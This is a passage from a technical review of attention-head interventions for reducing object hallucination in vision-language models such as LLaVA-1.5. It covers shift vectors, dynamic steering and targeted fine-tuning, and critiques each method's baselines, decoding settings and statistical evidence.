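LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR_S fell from 48.2% to 18.2% and its CHAIR_I from 14.2% to 3.8%. Its object F1, which also counts how many of the objects in the picture a caption mentions, hardly changed (76.4% to 76.7%). On AMBER, whose pictures do not come from COCO, the share of hallucinated objects also fell, from 6.0% to 3.6%. Shikra's CHAIR_S fell further, from 56.8% to 15.8%, but its object F1 dropped from 75.4% to 71.8%.

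To see what excluding inert tokens adds, Chen, Li and colleagues also chose heads by their full image attention share.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unmodified | Inert tokens included | Inert tokens excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR_S | 48.2% | 7.8% | 18.2% |
| CHAIR_I | 14.2% | 4.4% | 3.8% |
| Object F1 | 76.4% | 65.8% | 76.7% |
| MME perception | 1,472.5 | 1,399.0 | 1,483.9 |

The simpler selection gave the lower CHAIR_S. But CHAIR_I was about the same for both selections, so the drop in object F1 means the model left out many more objects that were in the picture with it. Excluding inert tokens therefore helped keep these objects in the captions but did not reduce hallucination further. This benefit may be overstated, because Chen, Li and colleagues adjusted the strength of the boost and the number of heads for their own selection, and a weaker boost might have suited the other heads better.

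It is also doubtful that inert tokens directly cause hallucination. Heads did attend to them more at hallucinated words, but when Chen, Li and colleagues reduced this attention while also using their method, CHAIR_S rose slightly, from 18.2% to between 19.0% and 20.2%. They think this suggests that suppressing the tokens is harmful, though differences of one or two points are within the margin of error for 500 captions. Masking them entirely made almost no difference on POPE. Inert tokens seem to matter mainly because they distort the ranking of heads.

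### ICT and its model, Inference-Time Intervention

VHR and HAVAE amplify information that a head already has about the current image. ICT instead adds a vector computed from other images.

The idea comes from Inference-Time Intervention, which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make text-only language models answer more truthfully. They trained a simple classifier on each head's outputs to tell true answers from false ones. They then selected the heads with the most accurate classifiers and shifted those heads' outputs toward true answers while the model was writing.

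In *ICT* (Image-Object Cross-Level Trusted Intervention), Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) follow the same steps but use clear and degraded pictures instead of true and false answers. Their method is close to a visual version of the earlier one, which they mention only once, in a list of related work.

The material consists of 1,500 POPE questions whose correct answer is yes. Suppose one of them asks about a cup in a photograph of a table. The program replaces the question with "What is it in the image?", adds the answer "cup", and runs the model on this text with different versions of the photograph:

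- For the image-level vector, it compares the clear photograph with one in which random noise covers the whole picture.
- For the object-level vector, it compares the clear photograph with one in which noise covers only the cup. Grounding DINO, an object detector, finds the area to cover.

The text is the same in both runs, so any difference in the heads' outputs comes from the picture. The program records the output of all 1,024 heads at the last token. The shift vector for head $h$ is the average difference over the $B$ pairs:

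$$S_h=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left(A_{i,h}-A_{i,h}'\right)$$

$A_{i,h}$ is the head's output for the clear version of picture $i$, and $A_{i,h}'$ is its output for the degraded version. If each output had only two numbers, and the outputs averaged (0.8, 0.1) for clear pictures and (0.5, 0.4) for degraded ones, the shift would be (0.3, −0.3).

To choose the heads, the program trains a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, on the outputs of each head. The classifier has to tell clear pictures from degraded ones, and the program tests it on pairs it has not seen. The $K$ heads with the most accurate classifiers receive the shift. The program does this separately for the two kinds of noise, which gives two lists of heads and two sets of vectors. During normal use, the new output of a head is

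$$o_h'=o_h+\mathbb{1}_h^{\text{img}}\,\alpha\,S_h^{\text{img}}+\mathbb{1}_h^{\text{obj}}\,\beta\,S_h^{\text{obj}}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the head is on the relevant list and 0 otherwise. A head on both lists receives both shifts.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ equal to $\beta$, tried strengths of 8, 16, 24 and 32, and let $K$ range from 32 to 256. These strengths are surprisingly high, because in the two-number example a strength of 1 would move the average blurred output to the average clear one. A strength of 8 adds (2.4, −2.4), which turns a normal clear output of (0.8, 0.1) into (3.2, −2.3). Real shifts may be small compared with the outputs, because differences between individual pictures partly cancel in the average, but the paper does not report their size.

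### What a fixed shift can do

VHR would double the output in this example to (1.6, 0.2), so whatever the head had extracted from the picture would have more influence. ICT adds the same vector to every picture, so the vector cannot contain information about whether this particular picture shows a chair.

It could still help indirectly. A head's output for a clear picture may include a signal that visual information is available, and strengthening that signal might lead later layers to rely more on the image. This is roughly what Chen, Zhang and colleagues intend. In two of their examples, the words of the question attended more to the image after the intervention, especially to the relevant objects. The model correctly said there was no horse in one picture, but in the other example it counted all four pieces of fruit when asked how many were uncut.

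The shift may make the model more inclined to say yes. All 1,500 pairs name an object that is in the picture, so the average difference between the clear and degraded versions could partly represent "the named object is visible". Adding it to a question about an absent object could then lead the model to wrongly answer yes.

A similar doubt applies to the heads the classifiers find. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the best heads for detecting noise across the whole picture are mostly in early layers, such as 4 and 10, and the best heads for detecting noise on the object are in later ones, such as 20 and 22. Chen, Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a division between heads for the overall scene and heads for fine detail. But the classifiers only have to recognise noise, and an early head could do this well without having anything to do with objects.

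### ICT's results

Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested ICT on nine sets of POPE questions, three splits for each of three photo collections (COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA). They report average F1 gains of 7.09 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 5.44 for Qwen-VL. The individual results in their main table average slightly less, about 6.6 and 5.2 points. The table below gives averages calculated from those results.

| Average gain in F1 (points) | Image-level shift only | Object-level shift only | Both |
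|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| Qwen-VL | 5.1 | 4.6 | 5.2 |

Either shift alone gives nearly the full gain, although the two act on heads mostly in different layers. Both may correct the same weakness, or much of the gain may come from something all three versions share, such as the way they produce their answers.

On four parts of MME that test the existence, number, position and colour of objects, ICT raised LLaVA's total by 80.51 points and Qwen-VL's by 34.67. The paper's introduction gives an average gain of 67.37, but these two figures average 57.59. On these tests, the image-level shift helped more than the object-level one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the objects in MME's pictures are usually prominent. ICT also added about 10 points on commonsense questions in both models.

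The ICT paper reports no CHAIR scores, so its evidence for captions consists of a few examples. In one, another method, VCD, described two background figures that were not in a painting of a woman, and ICT did not.

### Sampling, greedy decoding and the size of the gain

The largest problem with the POPE results is that the baseline and ICT used different decoding methods. According to the note on the main table, the unmodified models used direct sampling, which draws each answer at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. For ICT, Chen, Zhang and colleagues state in the appendix that they used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable option. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% for an object that is present, greedy decoding always answers correctly, while sampling answers "no" 30% of the time. Switching to greedy decoding can raise the score without changing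 the heads.

ICT's gain on COCO looks much smaller against baselines from other papers. ICT reaches an average F1 of 87.1% over the three splits, compared with 79.7% for the sampled LLaVA-1.5 baseline. But He and colleagues measured 85.0% for the unmodified model with greedy decoding, which would reduce the gain from 7.5 points to about 2. Compared with Liu and colleagues' original results for LLaVA-1.5, ICT is 2.7 points better on the random split and half a point worse on the adversarial one. These comparisons are rough because prompts and software may differ between papers, but the main result still lacks the greedy baseline it needs.

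The scores also show which answers improved. Half of POPE's correct answers are yes, so recall $R$, the share of present objects that the model confirms, follows from accuracy $A$ and F1. So does the share $W$ of absent objects that it wrongly affirms:

$$R=\frac{F_1(1-A)}{1-F_1},\qquad W=1-2A+R$$

Applied to LLaVA-1.5 and averaged over the three splits of each collection, these formulas give the following results:

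| | Present objects confirmed: baseline | ICT | Absent objects affirmed: baseline | ICT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 73% | 86% | 10% | 11% |
| A-OKVQA | 78% | 86% | 20% | 16% |
| GQA | 79% | 86% | 21% | 16% |

On COCO, the whole gain comes from recognizing objects that the baseline had missed. The model wrongly affirmed absent objects, the error that counts as object hallucination, slightly more often than before. On the other two collections, both kinds of error became rarer, so a greater tendency to answer "yes" cannot explain all the results. But greedy decoding alone would also be expected to reduce both.

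Judging by the same calculation, Chen, Zhang and colleagues probably used different ICT settings for different POPE splits. The splits differ in the absent objects they ask about. The baseline correctly answers yes for 73% of the present objects in all three COCO splits, as expected if the questions about those objects are the same. With ICT, the figures are 89%, 88% and 80%, whereas greedy decoding with a single setting would give the same answers to the same questions. They report searching 16 combinations of strength and number of heads, but don't say which questions they used to choose the best one.

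Another concern is that the shift vectors come from POPE. The benchmark has nine sets of 3,000 questions, half of them with the answer yes. The 1,500 questions used to derive the vectors must therefore be all the yes questions in COCO's random split, on which ICT is also tested. This overlap seems to matter less than the baseline. LLaVA's average gain was still 6.2 points on A-OKVQA and GQA, compared with 7.5 on COCO, and Qwen-VL's gain was about the same on COCO as on the other two.

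No one appears to have settled these questions by rerunning ICT on COCO. Cheng and colleagues compare Causal Route Gating with an ICT score that matches the average in the original ICT paper, so they probably copied it from there.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also call ICT "training-free", and it does leave the language model's weights unchanged. The finished vectors add almost no running time, but preparing them requires 1,500 labelled examples, an object detector, and a classifier for each of the 1,024 heads at both levels, followed by a search for the best settings.

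### Choosing the vector to suit the question

ICT uses the same vectors whatever the user asks. In *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) choose among several vectors according to the question. They also steer towards truthful answers as well as towards the image, which makes their method closer to Inference-Time Intervention than ICT is.

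The truthfulness vectors were computed from questions in two benchmarks, SEED and AMBER, sorted by meaning into four clusters. The model processed each question twice with the same picture, once followed by the right answer and once by a wrong one. Each cluster's vector is the average difference in the heads' outputs between the two runs. For a new question, a separate text model finds the most similar cluster, and the program adds that cluster's vector to the $K$ heads with the largest differences.

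The perception vector comes from pairs of clear and noisy pictures, as in ICT, but here the clear picture has a sentence with it listing objects that are in the picture, and the noisy one has a sentence listing objects that are not. The difference between the heads' outputs therefore reflects the change of words as well as the noise. ICT avoids this by keeping the text the same.

In LLaVA-1.5, the heads that responded most to true and false answers were mainly in layer 30, and those that responded most to noise were in layer 31. Yin and colleagues conclude that truthfulness and visual perception rely on different heads. The layer 31 result is hard to reconcile with ICT, which found the best heads for whole-picture noise in layers such as 4 and 10 of the same model.

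The disagreement may come from how the heads are ranked. ICT ranks heads by how reliably a classifier can separate their outputs, while Yin and colleagues rank them by the size of the difference, which favours layers with large outputs. If the layers are numbered from 0, layer 31 is also the last one, so a shift there cannot change what any other layer takes from the image and can only affect the choice of the next word.

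The ranking formula may be flawed. Yin and colleagues describe a head's score as the sum of its activation differences. If this means adding the vector's numbers with their signs, the shift of (0.3, −0.3) from the earlier example would score zero, and the program would skip a head that clearly responds to the picture.

### What varying the vector adds

On COCO captions, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S fell from 51.0% to 30.8% and its CHAIR_I from 15.2% to 11.4%. The starting point is close to the greedy baselines in other papers, so the problem with ICT's baseline probably does not affect this result much. Yin and colleagues also tested each vector alone:

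| | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | POPE accuracy | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 51.0% | 15.2% | 75.1% | 76.1% |
| Perception vector only | 42.4% | 13.2% | 81.4% | 82.0% |
| Truthfulness vector only | 34.2% | 11.7% | 81.7% | 82.4% |
| Both | 30.8% | 11.4% | 81.7% | 82.5% |

In captioning, the truthfulness vector, which steers these heads towards right answers, lowered CHAIR_S by 17 points on its own. That was twice the reduction from the perception vector, which steers them towards clear images.

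On POPE, by contrast, each vector alone gives almost the full gain. A likely reason is the baseline, whose accuracy and F1 match, to two decimal places, the sampled results for GQA's adversarial split in the ICT paper. Yin and colleagues ran their experiments at temperature 0, which amounts to greedy decoding. If the baseline was taken from the ICT paper, all three modified versions would share the same decoding advantage over the unmodified model.

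Yin and colleagues tested whether it helps to choose a truthfulness vector for each question by comparing their full method with a version that merges the vectors into one. On the four MME categories, the full method gave the best score in every category for both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL. The merged vector lowered Qwen-VL's score for questions about position. This is direct evidence for adapting the vector to the question, though they also used MME to choose four clusters over two, three or five.

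The case is weaker for captions, because the program chooses the cluster only from the text of the question. CHAIR tests usually repeat the same request to describe the image, and every image then gets the same vector. The large drop in CHAIR_S therefore cannot come from adapting to each image.

The clusters may reflect answer format as well as subject matter. Some questions are yes/no and others multiple-choice, and the program records the heads' outputs at the last token of the answer. Yin and colleagues show that the differences for the four clusters form separate groups on a plot, but answer format could contribute to that separation.

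The overall gain over ICT's published scores is small on POPE and MME. For LLaVA-1.5, average POPE accuracy on COCO is 86.8%, against 87.4% for ICT, and both score 85.3% on GQA. The total across the MME categories is 660, against 649 for ICT. The advantage is clearest on questions that need outside knowledge. Accuracy rose from 52.8% to 62.3% on ScienceQA and from 43.4% to 56.0% on ViQuAE, which asks about named people, places and things, while ICT left both almost unchanged. This improvement more likely comes from the truthfulness vectors, which are derived from right and wrong answers, but Yin and colleagues did not test the two vectors separately on these questions.

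Both methods still add their vectors with the same strength at every decoding step. *Steer Where It Matters* (2026) argues that the image strongly affects only a few steps in an answer, so a fixed strength applies much of the intervention at the wrong steps. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment with Causal Route Gating, intervening only at object words worked as well as intervening everywhere, which suggests that the same could be true of shift vectors.

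## What does fine-tuning only selected heads achieve?

Fine-tuning changes the selected heads permanently instead of correcting them at each decoding step. Yang and colleagues trained 30 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 heads to attend less to text, which lowered CHAIR_S from 51.8% to 35.0%. AD-HH lowered it further, to 29.6%, but fine-tuning preserved caption quality better. Sandhu and colleagues trained 32 heads on pairs of better and worse captions and lowered CHAIR_S from 37.0% to 26.5%, though the captions became much shorter.

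### Heads that ordinary training barely changes

The case for fine-tuning particular heads starts from the slow change in LLaVA's top three hallucination heads during visual instruction tuning, the stage that teaches it to follow requests about images. Yang and colleagues measured how far each head's attention map had moved by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the old distribution $p$ and the new one $q$:

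$$\text{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. A JSD of 0 means nothing has changed. A head that moved from 80% text and 20% image to 60% text and 40% image would have a JSD of about 0.024.

Yang and colleagues call the slow-changing heads "lazy" and conclude that training should target them directly.

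They do not establish why these heads change so little. One possible reason is that ordinary training rewards only correct next-word predictions, many of which the model can already make from language habits. If most photographs of a laid table show a fork, a head that suggests "fork" after "cup" will usually be right, and training will change it little.

Other papers report findings consistent with parts of this account. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (2026) also reports that the heads most sensitive to hallucination inherit their attention to text from the base language model. According to *SparseMM* (2025), some other heads learn to focus on visual information during instruction tuning. In *VERA* (2026), the top 5% of heads scored about 25% higher at retrieving visual evidence after full fine-tuning of Qwen3-VL-8B. Ordinary training may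 therefore mainly strengthen heads that already use the image.

### A penalty on attention to text

Yang and colleagues call their method targeted fine-tuning of hallucination heads, or TF-HH. For each training example, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[-\log P_M(y_t\mid v,x,y_{<t})+\lambda\sum_{h\in H}\log A_h^{\text{text}}(v,x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

The term with $P_M$ is the usual next-token loss, which is small when the model gives the correct next word a high probability. The other term is the penalty, where $A_h^{\text{text}}$ is the text attention share of head $h$, $H$ is the set of selected heads, and the weight $\lambda$ is 2. If a head's text share halves, the loss falls by 2 × ln 2 ≈ 1.39, whether the share drops from 0.80 to 0.40 or from 0.40 to 0.20.

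The paper does not discuss one consequence of the logarithm, which is that the penalty always rewards a lower text share, because $\log A$ keeps falling as $A$ approaches zero. AD-HH does not change a head whose text share is below the threshold, but TF-HH has no such limit. Only the next-token loss and the short training run keep the heads' text share from falling to zero.

The penalty also has the weakest effect on the heads that rely most on text. Lowering all of a head's text scores by a small amount $\delta$ reduces $\log A$ by about $(1-A)\,\delta$. The reduction is only $0.1\,\delta$ for a head with a text share of 0.9, compared with $0.9\,\delta$ for a head with a share of 0.1. Heads that attend almost entirely to text may therefore change slowly under this loss too.

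The penalty also looks very strong in the printed formula, which sums over the heads. If all 30 heads halved their text shares, the loss would fall by about 42 per token, whereas giving the correct word a probability of 50% adds only 0.69 to the loss. The program may average over the heads instead.

The loss also does not specify where the freed attention should go. The system prompt does not count as text here, so a head could satisfy the penalty by attending more to it. In the AD-HH example, halving head A's text share of 0.62 would free 0.31, and the penalty would be the same whether this went to the image or to the system prompt. The next-token loss should favour the image wherever it helps to predict the next word. In two examples in the paper, the top hallucination head shifted attention towards the image, and the model then named an object that was in it. The paper does not give the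 average shift across all the trained heads.

### What the training changes

TF-HH fine-tunes 30 heads in LLaVA and 20 in MiniGPT-4, ten more in each model than AD-HH covers. Yang and colleagues added these heads to give the training more capacity. Training runs for 200 steps of 128 examples each, 25,600 in total. For LLaVA, the examples come from the instruction data the model had already been trained on, so new data cannot explain the improvement. The run uses less than 3% of the compute of the original instruction tuning.

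TF-HH trains only the query and key matrices in each selected head. It can therefore change how much weight the head gives each token without directly changing how the head transforms the token's information.

When Yang and colleagues also trained the value matrices, LLaVA's CHAIR_I rose to 20.86%, compared with 13.3% in the unmodified model and 8.7% when only the queries and keys were trained. Text quality also fell. They suspect that training the values disrupts the vector space that the rest of the model has learned to use.

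The penalty itself may add to the problem. A head's values don't affect its own attention weights, but they do change the token vectors that later layers receive. Training could lower the penalty by distorting these vectors until heads in later layers attend less to text. Nobody has tested this. Training values is not always harmful, though. Sandhu and colleagues trained them with a different loss and much smaller changes, and hallucination fell.

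TF-HH also trains the model's output layer, which converts the final token vector into a score for each word. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, this layer has about 131 million weights. The query and key matrices of the 30 selected heads have about 31 million, so roughly four-fifths of the weights that TF-HH trains are outside those heads. Training the output layer probably does not account for the result by itself, because fine-tuning 30 random heads brought no improvement. This inference holds only if the random-head run also trained the output layer.

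### Fine-tuning compared with AD-HH

Each cell shows CHAIR_S, then CHAIR_I, in per cent.

| | Greedy | AD-HH | TF-HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, COCO | 51.8 / 13.3 | 29.6 / 8.0 | 35.0 / 8.7 |
| MiniGPT-4, COCO | 40.6 / 13.7 | 35.2 / 11.7 | 32.0 / 11.4 |
| LLaVA, Nocaps | 43.2 / 14.3 | 35.6 / 9.4 | 35.4 / 11.1 |
| MiniGPT-4, Nocaps | 57.4 / 20.0 | 46.8 / 16.2 | 45.2 / 16.8 |

On COCO, the fine-tuning method TF-HH reduced CHAIR_S by 32% in LLaVA and 21% in MiniGPT-4, relative to greedy decoding. AD-HH did better than TF-HH by 5.4 points in LLaVA and worse by 3.2 points in MiniGPT-4. Both gaps are less than twice the standard error of about 3 points, so neither method is clearly better. In MiniGPT-4, TF-HH's drop of 8.6 points is nearly three standard errors, which is stronger evidence than AD-HH's result that intervening on selected heads reduces hallucination in that model.

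The two methods differ more clearly in text quality. TF-HH raised BLEU from 17.9 to 18.8 on COCO and from 24.6 to 25.5 on Nocaps, where AD-HH had lowered it. ROUGE and METEOR, two other measures of overlap with reference captions, also rose on both datasets.

Three students also rated 500 captions per method from 1 to 5. The average score for avoiding hallucination was 3.25 for unmodified LLaVA, 3.87 for AD-HH and 3.78 for TF-HH. For fluency and descriptive quality, the averages were 3.99, 3.85 and 4.01, in the same order. Yang and colleagues do not report how far the raters agreed or whether they knew which method had produced each caption, so small differences mean little. Still, both the ratings and the automatic scores show a slight loss of quality with AD-HH and none with TF-HH.

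This difference makes sense because AD-HH can remove attention to text that is necessary for writing the sentence. During fine-tuning, the next-token loss penalizes changes that make words harder to predict, and it gives the other words in the sentence as much weight as the object names.

On MM-Vet, which tests several abilities, TF-HH raised MiniGPT-4's total from 22.2 to 27.3, compared with 23.8 for AD-HH. The model improved in all six categories, including knowledge and language generation, where AD-HH had slightly lowered its scores. LLaVA gained less, rising from 31.4 to 32.5 with TF-HH, compared with 34.3 for AD-HH. TF-HH raised LLaVA's mathematics score from 7.7 to 11.5, a gain that one more correct answer out of 26 would produce. On MME, the two methods' scores differed by less than one point.

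Some of these gains could come from extra training alone. The paper does not test this by training the same 30 heads with $\lambda$ set to zero, which would leave only the next-token loss, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed.

### An adapter limited to 32 heads

Sandhu and colleagues had found 32 heads by combining attention measurements with head removal. They trained these heads to make the model more likely to produce one caption than another, without setting a target for attention.

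Their training uses LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights frozen and adds a small trainable correction to them:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, each query, key or value matrix $W$ covers all 32 heads of a layer. It is 4,096 by 4,096, so it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With the rank $r$ set to 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain only about 65,000. The scale $\alpha$ is 16, twice the rank, so the program doubles $BA$ before adding it to $W$.

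An ordinary LoRA adapter would change every head in the layer, so Sandhu and colleagues mask the training signal so that only the selected heads are trained. Each head has its own 128 rows in $W$. LoRA normally starts with $B$ at zero, so if the mask blocks updates to the other heads' rows of $B$, those rows stay at zero and the other heads' weights don't change.

Each training example is a photograph with two captions. The preferred one is a human-written COCO caption, and the rejected one is a caption in which LLaVA itself had hallucinated an object. The loss follows direct preference optimisation (DPO), which in its usual form is

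$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(y^+)}{P_0(y^+)}-\log\frac{P_\theta(y^-)}{P_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

$P_\theta$ is the probability of a caption under the model with the adapter, and $P_0$ is its probability under the original model. The preferred caption is $y^+$ and the rejected one is $y^-$. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the loss responds. At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred caption gains probability relative to the rejected one.

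The loss compares whole captions, so it does not identify the false object. Suppose the model describes a kitchen in four sentences and invents an oven, while a one-sentence human caption mentions only a refrigerator and a sink. The captions also differ in length, style and detail, and training can lower the loss by changing any of these. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge that the short human captions push the adapter towards shorter output. Pairs that differed only in the invented object would have given a cleaner training signal.

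The training material also overlaps with the test, because CHAIR relies partly on the human COCO captions that serve as the preferred answers in training. The adapter may therefore learn to name the kinds of object that COCO's annotators tend to record, and avoid real objects that they tend to leave out. That would lower CHAIR without improving the model's recognition of objects. TF-HH passed a test on Nocaps photographs with objects outside COCO's categories, but Sandhu and colleagues tested only on COCO.

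### A penalty on object words

Sandhu and colleagues combine the adapter with a rule that acts while the model writes. At each decoding step, the program calculates a grounding score, the average image attention share of the 32 heads:

$$g_t=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{image}}a_{h,i}}{\sum_{j}a_{h,j}}$$

If this score is below a threshold $\theta$, the program lowers the score $\ell_v$ of every word $v$ on a list of COCO object names:

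$$\ell_v\leftarrow\ell_v+\lambda\min(0,\,g_t-\theta)$$

The main experiment uses a $\theta$ of 0.08 and a $\lambda$ of 10. If the heads put only 5% of their attention on the image just before the model writes "fork", the word's score drops by 10 × (0.08 − 0.05) = 0.3 points. This multiplies its odds relative to non-object words by $e^{-0.3}$, or about 0.74. If "fork" had a probability of 40% and no other object word was likely, its probability would fall to about 33%.

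The rule is mild by design. Even if the heads gave the image no attention, the penalty would be only 0.8 points and "fork" would still have a probability of 23%. Under greedy decoding, the rule can change the output only when a non-object word already scores almost as high as the object word.

The rule also cannot help the model choose between objects. If "fork" and "cup" are both candidates, it lowers both equally, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same whichever one is in the picture. It makes the model less likely to name an object at that point in the sentence. Sandhu and colleagues therefore describe it as a conservative guard and do not claim that it establishes whether an object is present.

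### What the adapter and the penalty achieve

The table shows the results on 400 COCO images that Sandhu and colleagues had held out, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.0% (32.3–41.8) | 15.6% (13.3–18.0) |
| Adapter only | 26.5% (22.3–30.8) | 10.4% (8.6–12.5) |
| Penalty only | 31.0% (26.5–35.8) | 14.1% (11.7–16.5) |
| Adapter and penalty | 23.0% (19.0–27.0) | 9.6% (7.6–11.6) |

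Every version described the same photographs, so the differences between versions are more informative than the separate intervals for each version. The adapter lowered CHAIR_S by 10.5 points (interval 5.5 to 15.8), and adding the penalty increased the reduction to 14.0 points (interval 9.0 to 19.0).

Sandhu and colleagues tested these differences by randomly swapping the two captions' results for individual photographs 10,000 times and counting how often this produced a gap as large as the real one. For the adapter, with or without the penalty, it almost never did (p = 0.0002 or less). The evidence that the penalty alone reduced CHAIR_S was weaker (p = 0.03), and its effect on CHAIR_I could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

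It is less clear how much the penalty adds to the adapter. The difference between 26.5% and 23.0% amounts to 14 of the 400 captions, and the paper tests each version only against the unmodified model. In further runs with limits of 64 and 128 tokens, the penalty lowered the adapter's CHAIR_S only from 22.25% to 21.5%, a difference of three captions. Varying the threshold between 0.04 and 0.12 also made little difference.

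The adapter's main result, 26.5%, reappears in these further runs as its figure for a limit of 80 tokens, but the figure for 128 tokens is lower, at 22.25%. Under greedy decoding, a higher limit can only add words to the end of a caption, so it cannot remove a hallucination that was already there. The runs must have differed in some other way, perhaps in the adapter or the decoding settings. All the runs show a reduction compared with the unmodified model, but the size of that reduction is less certain than the confidence intervals suggest.

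### Penalising text or rewarding better captions

TF-HH's loss is based on the theory that these heads cause hallucination by attending too much to text. If the theory is right, the penalty corrects the cause directly and needs no special captions, but if some of the text attention is harmless, training also discourages useful behaviour.

The preference loss does not specify how attention should change, so training can alter the selected heads' queries, keys or values in any way that favours the better caption, even if the change is unrelated to attending to the image. The quality of the caption pairs therefore matters much more. Sandhu and colleagues do not report whether the heads attended more to the image after training, so the improvement could come from using the image differently or just from naming fewer objects.

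Preference training can increase attention to the image even when the loss has no term for attention. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) used such a loss, and the image's share of attention still rose almost steadily over four epochs in some upper layers, such as 22, 27 and 30. However, its preference pairs were built so that the better answer depended on changes to the image. Pairing short human captions with long model captions does not guarantee this dependence.

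Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind What Matters for Reasoning*, use an attention loss that depends on where in the picture the heads look. A segmentation program marks the region $R$ that matters for an answer, and the training adds this loss to the usual next-token loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{region}}=-\log\frac{\sum_{i\in R}e^{\tilde Z_i}}{\sum_{i\in\text{image}}e^{\tilde Z_i}}$$

$\tilde Z_i$ is the average attention score that the selected heads give image token $i$. The loss is 1.20 if 30% of the attention within the image falls on the marked region, and 0.51 if 60% does. Text tokens do not appear in the formula. The selected heads determine the loss, but the LoRA training is not described as limited to their weights.

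In Qwen3-VL-2B, the region loss raised the POPE score from 89.0 to 89.9 and the score on HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and language bias, from 44.1 to 49.1. LoRA training with only the next-token loss lowered the scores to 84.5 and 35.3. This comparison is close to the one missing from the TF-HH experiments, and it suggests that the attention term, not the additional training, caused the improvement. The selected heads' total attention to the image fell slightly, so for these yes/no questions, attention to the right part of the image may matter more than the total amount.

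### Training a different part of the model

Limited training outside the attention heads can also reduce hallucination. In *Look Closer! An Adversarial Parametric Editing Framework for Hallucination Mitigation in VLMs*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) find the layer whose internal vectors differ most between accurate and hallucinated descriptions, then train one matrix in that layer's MLP. During training, they add an artificial prefix that encourages the model to ignore the image, and adjust the matrix so that the model describes the image accurately anyway.

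In LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_S fell from 56.4% to 39.3%, and the share of attention on the image rose from 29.7% to 33.7%, although the training had not modified any attention head. A prompt asking for visible details lowered CHAIR_S to 45.8% without any training, so much of the reduction may have a simpler cause. Still, training elsewhere in the model can change what the heads attend to, so TF-HH's successful repair of 30 heads does not prove that the fault began in them.

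## Does acting on selected heads beat rescaling attention everywhere?

Changing heads chosen by a ranking reduces hallucination more than changing random heads. In tests by Yang et al. and Sandhu et al., changing random heads helped little or not at all. It is much less certain that selecting heads beats changing all of them. Causal Route Gating and VIB-Probe score slightly better than PAI in their own papers, but they also do something different to each head, so the advantage may not come from the selection.

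### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test applies the same operation at the same strength to the selected heads, to randomly chosen heads, and to all heads. If acting on the selected heads works no better than acting on all of them, ranking the heads is unnecessary.

Equal strength is hard to define for the third version. Removing text attention from 20 heads affects 2% of the 1,024 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Removing it from all of them would stop the model from using the words it had already written, and its captions would become incoherent. That would be weak evidence for selecting heads, because a much weaker change to every head might still work well. A better test would use a range of strengths for each version and compare hallucination rates at equal caption quality.

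The table shows which versions the main experiments in five papers include, and whether they report PAI alongside.

| Experiment | Operation | Random heads | All heads | PAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, scaling | Less text or more image attention | Yes | No | No |
| Yang and colleagues, AD-HH | Removing text attention above a threshold | No | No | No |
| Yang and colleagues, fine-tuning | Training weights | Yes | Yes, all parameters | No |
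| Sandhu and colleagues | Training an adapter | Yes, matched by layer | No | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | Damping the text part | No | No | Yes |
| He and colleagues | Doubling outputs | No, but one fixed set | No | No |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | Adding shift vectors | No | No, but varying numbers of heads | No |

Only the fine-tuning experiment has all three versions, and it is unclear whether they used the same training loss.

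### Selected heads against random heads

Yang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO validation images while they multiplied the text attention of either hallucination heads or random heads by a factor between 0 and 1. As the factor fell, CHAIR_I dropped much further with the hallucination heads. They tested a range of factors, so the difference does not depend on a single setting.

The paper shows these results only as curves and does not report the number of random sets or which layers they came from. Hallucination heads are mostly in the middle and deep layers, while random sets drawn from all layers would also include many early heads. Some of the gap between hallucination heads and random sets could therefore be due to layer depth.

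The same factor also removes different amounts of text attention from different heads. Suppose a hallucination head and a non-hallucination head each put 25% of their weight on the system prompt. At the average ratios for their groups, 4.75 to 1 and 1.35 to 1, they put 62% and 43% on text, so a factor of 0 removes 62 percentage points from the first and 43 from the second. A factor of about 0.3 would remove 43 points from the hallucination head, so one could correct for the difference by comparing the two curves at different factors.

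Heads that rely heavily on text without causing hallucination, such as head 4 in layer 31, would make a stricter control than random heads. If removing attention to text in 20 of them left CHAIR_I unchanged, reduced attention to text alone could not explain the benefit. It would also help to know how the random-head version affected caption quality, since the BLEU curve covers only hallucination heads.

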